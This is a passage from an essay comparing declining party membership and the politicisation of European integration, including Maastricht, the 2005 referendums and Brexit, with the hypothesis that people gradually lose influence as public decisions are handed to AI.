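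Elections continued because parties still had to recruit candidates and form governments, but parties did less to combine citizens' demands into programmes that offered a real choice. Governments also left more decisions to regulators, judges and other unelected experts. Mair recounts that in 1997 Alan Blinder, a former deputy head of the US Federal Reserve, suggested leaving health and welfare policy to such experts too. Voters could still replace a government, but the next one would have fewer decisions to make and less reason to make them differently.

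### How far membership fell

*Going, going, . . . gone?* (van Biezen, Mair and Poguntke 2012) compiles membership figures for parties in 27 European democracies. By about 2008, an average of 4.7 percent of the electorate belonged to a party. In the 13 long-established democracies, the share had fallen by nearly five percentage points since 1980, and the number of members had almost halved. In Austria, the share fell from 28 percent to 17 percent. British parties lost nearly 1.2 million members, more than two-thirds of their membership.

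Party membership rose in Spain and Greece, but from a very low level after their dictatorships ended. Parties may exaggerate their own figures, though a 2008 survey covering 23 of the countries gave similar results. Many parties seemed not to care about the losses, which fits Mair's claim that they no longer needed members very much.

The latest figures are more mixed. *Party Membership in Contemporary Europe* (Hefele and Muzergues, 2026) describes membership as falling while taking new forms, such as networks of supporters who don't pay full dues. In Germany, membership of the parties in parliament rose by 3.2 percent in 2024, the year the governing coalition collapsed. osna.fm's *German Party Membership Surges After 35 Years* called it the first sustained increase in 35 years. But the three main governing parties each lost 2 to 3 percent of their members in 2025, according to osna.fm's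 *CDU, CSU, SPD Each Down 2‑3% Amid Political Shift*.

British party membership may have more than doubled as a share of the electorate, from 1.2 percent in 2008 to about 2.6 percent in March 2026. The later figure comes from a tally in *Political party affiliation in the United Kingdom*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. It is uncertain because, as the BBC notes, British parties have no legal duty to publish their membership numbers. Reform UK, which began as the Brexit Party, had more members than Labour by December 2025. Labour lost over a fifth of its members that year, according to LabourList's *Labour membership drops by more than a fifth in 2025* (2026).

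### Whether elections lost their hold on policy

Critics of Mair's argument reply that people can leave a party without giving up on politics. Rodríguez-Teruel, Correa and Barberà found in European survey data from the past twenty years that party activism was stable or rising while formal membership fell. The decline was also uneven. Of 47 parties in six countries, about 23 percent kept or increased their membership between 1960 and 2010, according to LSE's *Not all European parties are losing members*.

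Van Haute points out in *Party membership in Europe* that most studies begin in 1945, when membership was exceptionally high. Large membership parties had been rare before the war, so some of the later decline may be a return to earlier levels. A researcher who used 1945 as the baseline could mistake that return for the end of normal democratic life.

More basically, membership doesn't measure influence over policy. Hefele and Muzergues report that parties in the Western Balkans have many members partly because joining can lead to jobs and public services. Those members may have little say in what the party does. A party with hardly any members could also still carry out the programme people voted for. To test Mair's claim about policy, researchers would have to compare what different parties did in office and check whether policy changed when voters' views did. His evidence that citizens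 and parties grew apart is therefore much stronger than his evidence that elections no longer controlled policy.

Many citizens eventually turned to parties that campaigned against the established ones. Van Haute reports that membership of radical-right parties has grown so much that some scholars call them the new mass parties. No single event seems to have started this shift, and it began long after the older parties had started to lose members. The shift showed that voters could still remove governments and build new parties, but it is less clear whether they regained much influence. Gordon-Farleigh (2024), in a review of *Ruling the Void*, suggests that the period of disengagement may be over but that the intense politics since the financial crisis has been less effective than earlier popular movements.

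### Powers transferred one treaty at a time

In 1957 six countries signed the Treaty of Rome, which set up a common market. In the 1960s the European Court of Justice ruled that European law took precedence over national law. The Single European Act of 1986 let ministers outvote one another on many more subjects, and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set out the steps toward a single currency. Every government had to agree to each treaty, and each country then ratified it under its own rules.

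The neofunctionalists, an early school of integration theorists, expected each step of integration to create pressure for another. For example, once countries had removed tariffs, differences in product standards became a more important obstacle to trade. Common standards then required someone to enforce them. Each decision changed the choices available next, as it did with the court that kept accepting an executive's claims, but here much of the pressure came from practical problems that the previous step had exposed.

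It is arguable whether European integration lacked an aggrandizer. Jean Monnet, one of its founders, openly wanted a European federation, and the Treaty of Rome called for an "ever closer union". The European Commission and the European Court of Justice gained authority as integration went on, but neither could impose a new treaty. National ministers also gained power, because they could agree to laws in Brussels that their own parliaments then found hard to change. Exporters got a larger market and consumers got cheaper goods, so people had reasons to support the changes even if they knew their own parliament was losing powers.

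For decades, most citizens neither demanded integration nor resisted it. Governments rarely asked voters for explicit approval, as openDemocracy notes, but could rely on a basic level of unspoken support, which scholars call a permissive consensus. Most people saw tariffs and farm prices as technical subjects, and the main parties in most member states broadly agreed about Europe, so general elections gave voters little reason to form an opinion. Anyone could read a treaty, but working out how much power had moved in total took far more effort. Britain was an exception in that it did consult its voters, who chose by two to one in 1975 to stay in.

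### When voters began to object

Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992, and accepted it the following year only after Denmark won exemptions from parts of it. Hooghe and Marks (2009), in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*, argue that elections and referendums turned European integration into a subject of open political conflict. Governments could no longer settle it among themselves, because the preferences of the public and national parties had become decisive. Hooghe and Marks call this a constraining dissensus.

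In their theory, people's views about which level of government should hold power depend on efficiency, on who gains and loses, and on identity, which is critical to the conflict over Europe. A shared rule might make trade cheaper and still anger people who think only their own nation should write its laws. A party that opposes integration can campaign on that anger, and established parties can't easily answer it by pointing to economic benefits.

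A referendum also lets voters decide on Europe separately from other issues. Suppose two parties hold 90 percent of the seats in a parliament and both support a treaty, but 55 percent of the country's voters oppose it. If most people choose between those parties based on taxes and health care, parliament will ratify the treaty easily, but the same voters would reject it in a referendum. A referendum gives opponents a shared signal, like the election date in Fearon's model, so they don't have to agree on which of many small legal changes to resist.

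On 29 May 2005, about 55 percent of French voters rejected a proposed constitution for the European Union. Three days later, about 62 percent of Dutch voters also rejected it. Governments abandoned the constitution but put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which the French and Dutch parliaments ratified without another referendum.

Hodson and Puetter (2019) object to Hooghe and Marks on similar grounds. They point out that integration intensified after Maastricht and argue that mainstream governing parties got around public opposition. The Lisbon Treaty is good evidence for this view, but it is harder to say that British governments got around the referendum of 23 June 2016, when 52 percent of voters chose to leave the European Union.

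Prime Minister David Cameron had promised the referendum in 2013, under pressure from the UK Independence Party and members of his own party. The Leave campaign's slogan, "Take back control", presented decades of legal change as one loss that voters could reverse on a single day. The campaign made Brussels its opponent, although British governments had agreed to every treaty since Britain joined in 1973.

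Britain left the European Union on 31 January 2020, using a withdrawal clause that the Lisbon Treaty had introduced. Leaving did not undo all the effects of membership. Parliament at first kept most EU rules as British law, and in 2023 the government dropped a plan to let those that remained expire automatically. British firms that export to the EU still have to meet its product standards, even though Britain no longer has a vote on those standards.

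### Comparing the four processes

Any lesson from these cases for gradual disempowerment is an inference, because Mair, Hooghe and Marks were not writing about AI. The last column of the table describes a hypothesis, unlike the other three, which describe things that have happened.

| Question | Withdrawal of citizens and parties | European integration | Executive aggrandizement | Gradual disempowerment |
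|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained? | Party leaders and unelected experts | National ministers, European institutions, exporters and consumers | The leader and his allies | Owners of AI and users of cheaper services at first, but possibly no person in the end |
| What could citizens see? | Parties that seemed distant and alike | Each treaty, but rarely the total | New laws and dismissed judges, often with a plausible excuse | Lost jobs and faster services, but little of the lost influence |
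| When did resistance come? | Gradually, long after membership began to fall | Mainly from 1992, 35 years after the Treaty of Rome | Often while the leader was still in office | Unknown |
| What set it off? | New parties campaigning against established ones | Referendums and parties opposed to integration | A clear transgression or a contested election | Perhaps mass lay-offs, a serious incident or a vote |
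| What could it still reverse? | Who governed, and perhaps how parties treated voters | A treaty for a few years, or one country's membership | The leader's hold on office, then his laws and appointments | Less and less as people lost their leverage |
| Did the state still depend on its people? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less and less |

People resisted in both European cases, even without an aggrandizer to oppose, though the lack of one may have helped to delay their resistance. Politicians seeking votes told them what they had lost and whom to hold responsible, and a politician could do the same with automation. A legislature might even hold a referendum on which public decisions must be made by a person.

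Both cases probably make resistance look more likely than it is. Scholars have written so much about them partly because voters eventually objected, and a gradual loss that nobody opposed would be much easier to overlook. Resistance that comes this late may also be harder to act on after decisions have been handed to AI. Britain could still leave the EU after 47 years because it had kept its own parliament, courts and civil service. An agency that had automated its decisions for that long might have no officials left with experience of making them.

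The main difference from gradual disempowerment is that European states depended on their people throughout. In 2016 most members of the British Parliament wanted to stay in the European Union, yet Parliament carried out the referendum vote to leave, partly because members expected voters to punish them if they didn't. This is some evidence that a vote can bind politicians who dislike the outcome. But the people who voted also paid the taxes and staffed the ministries, so the case can't show whether their votes would have been enough if the government had needed nothing else from them.
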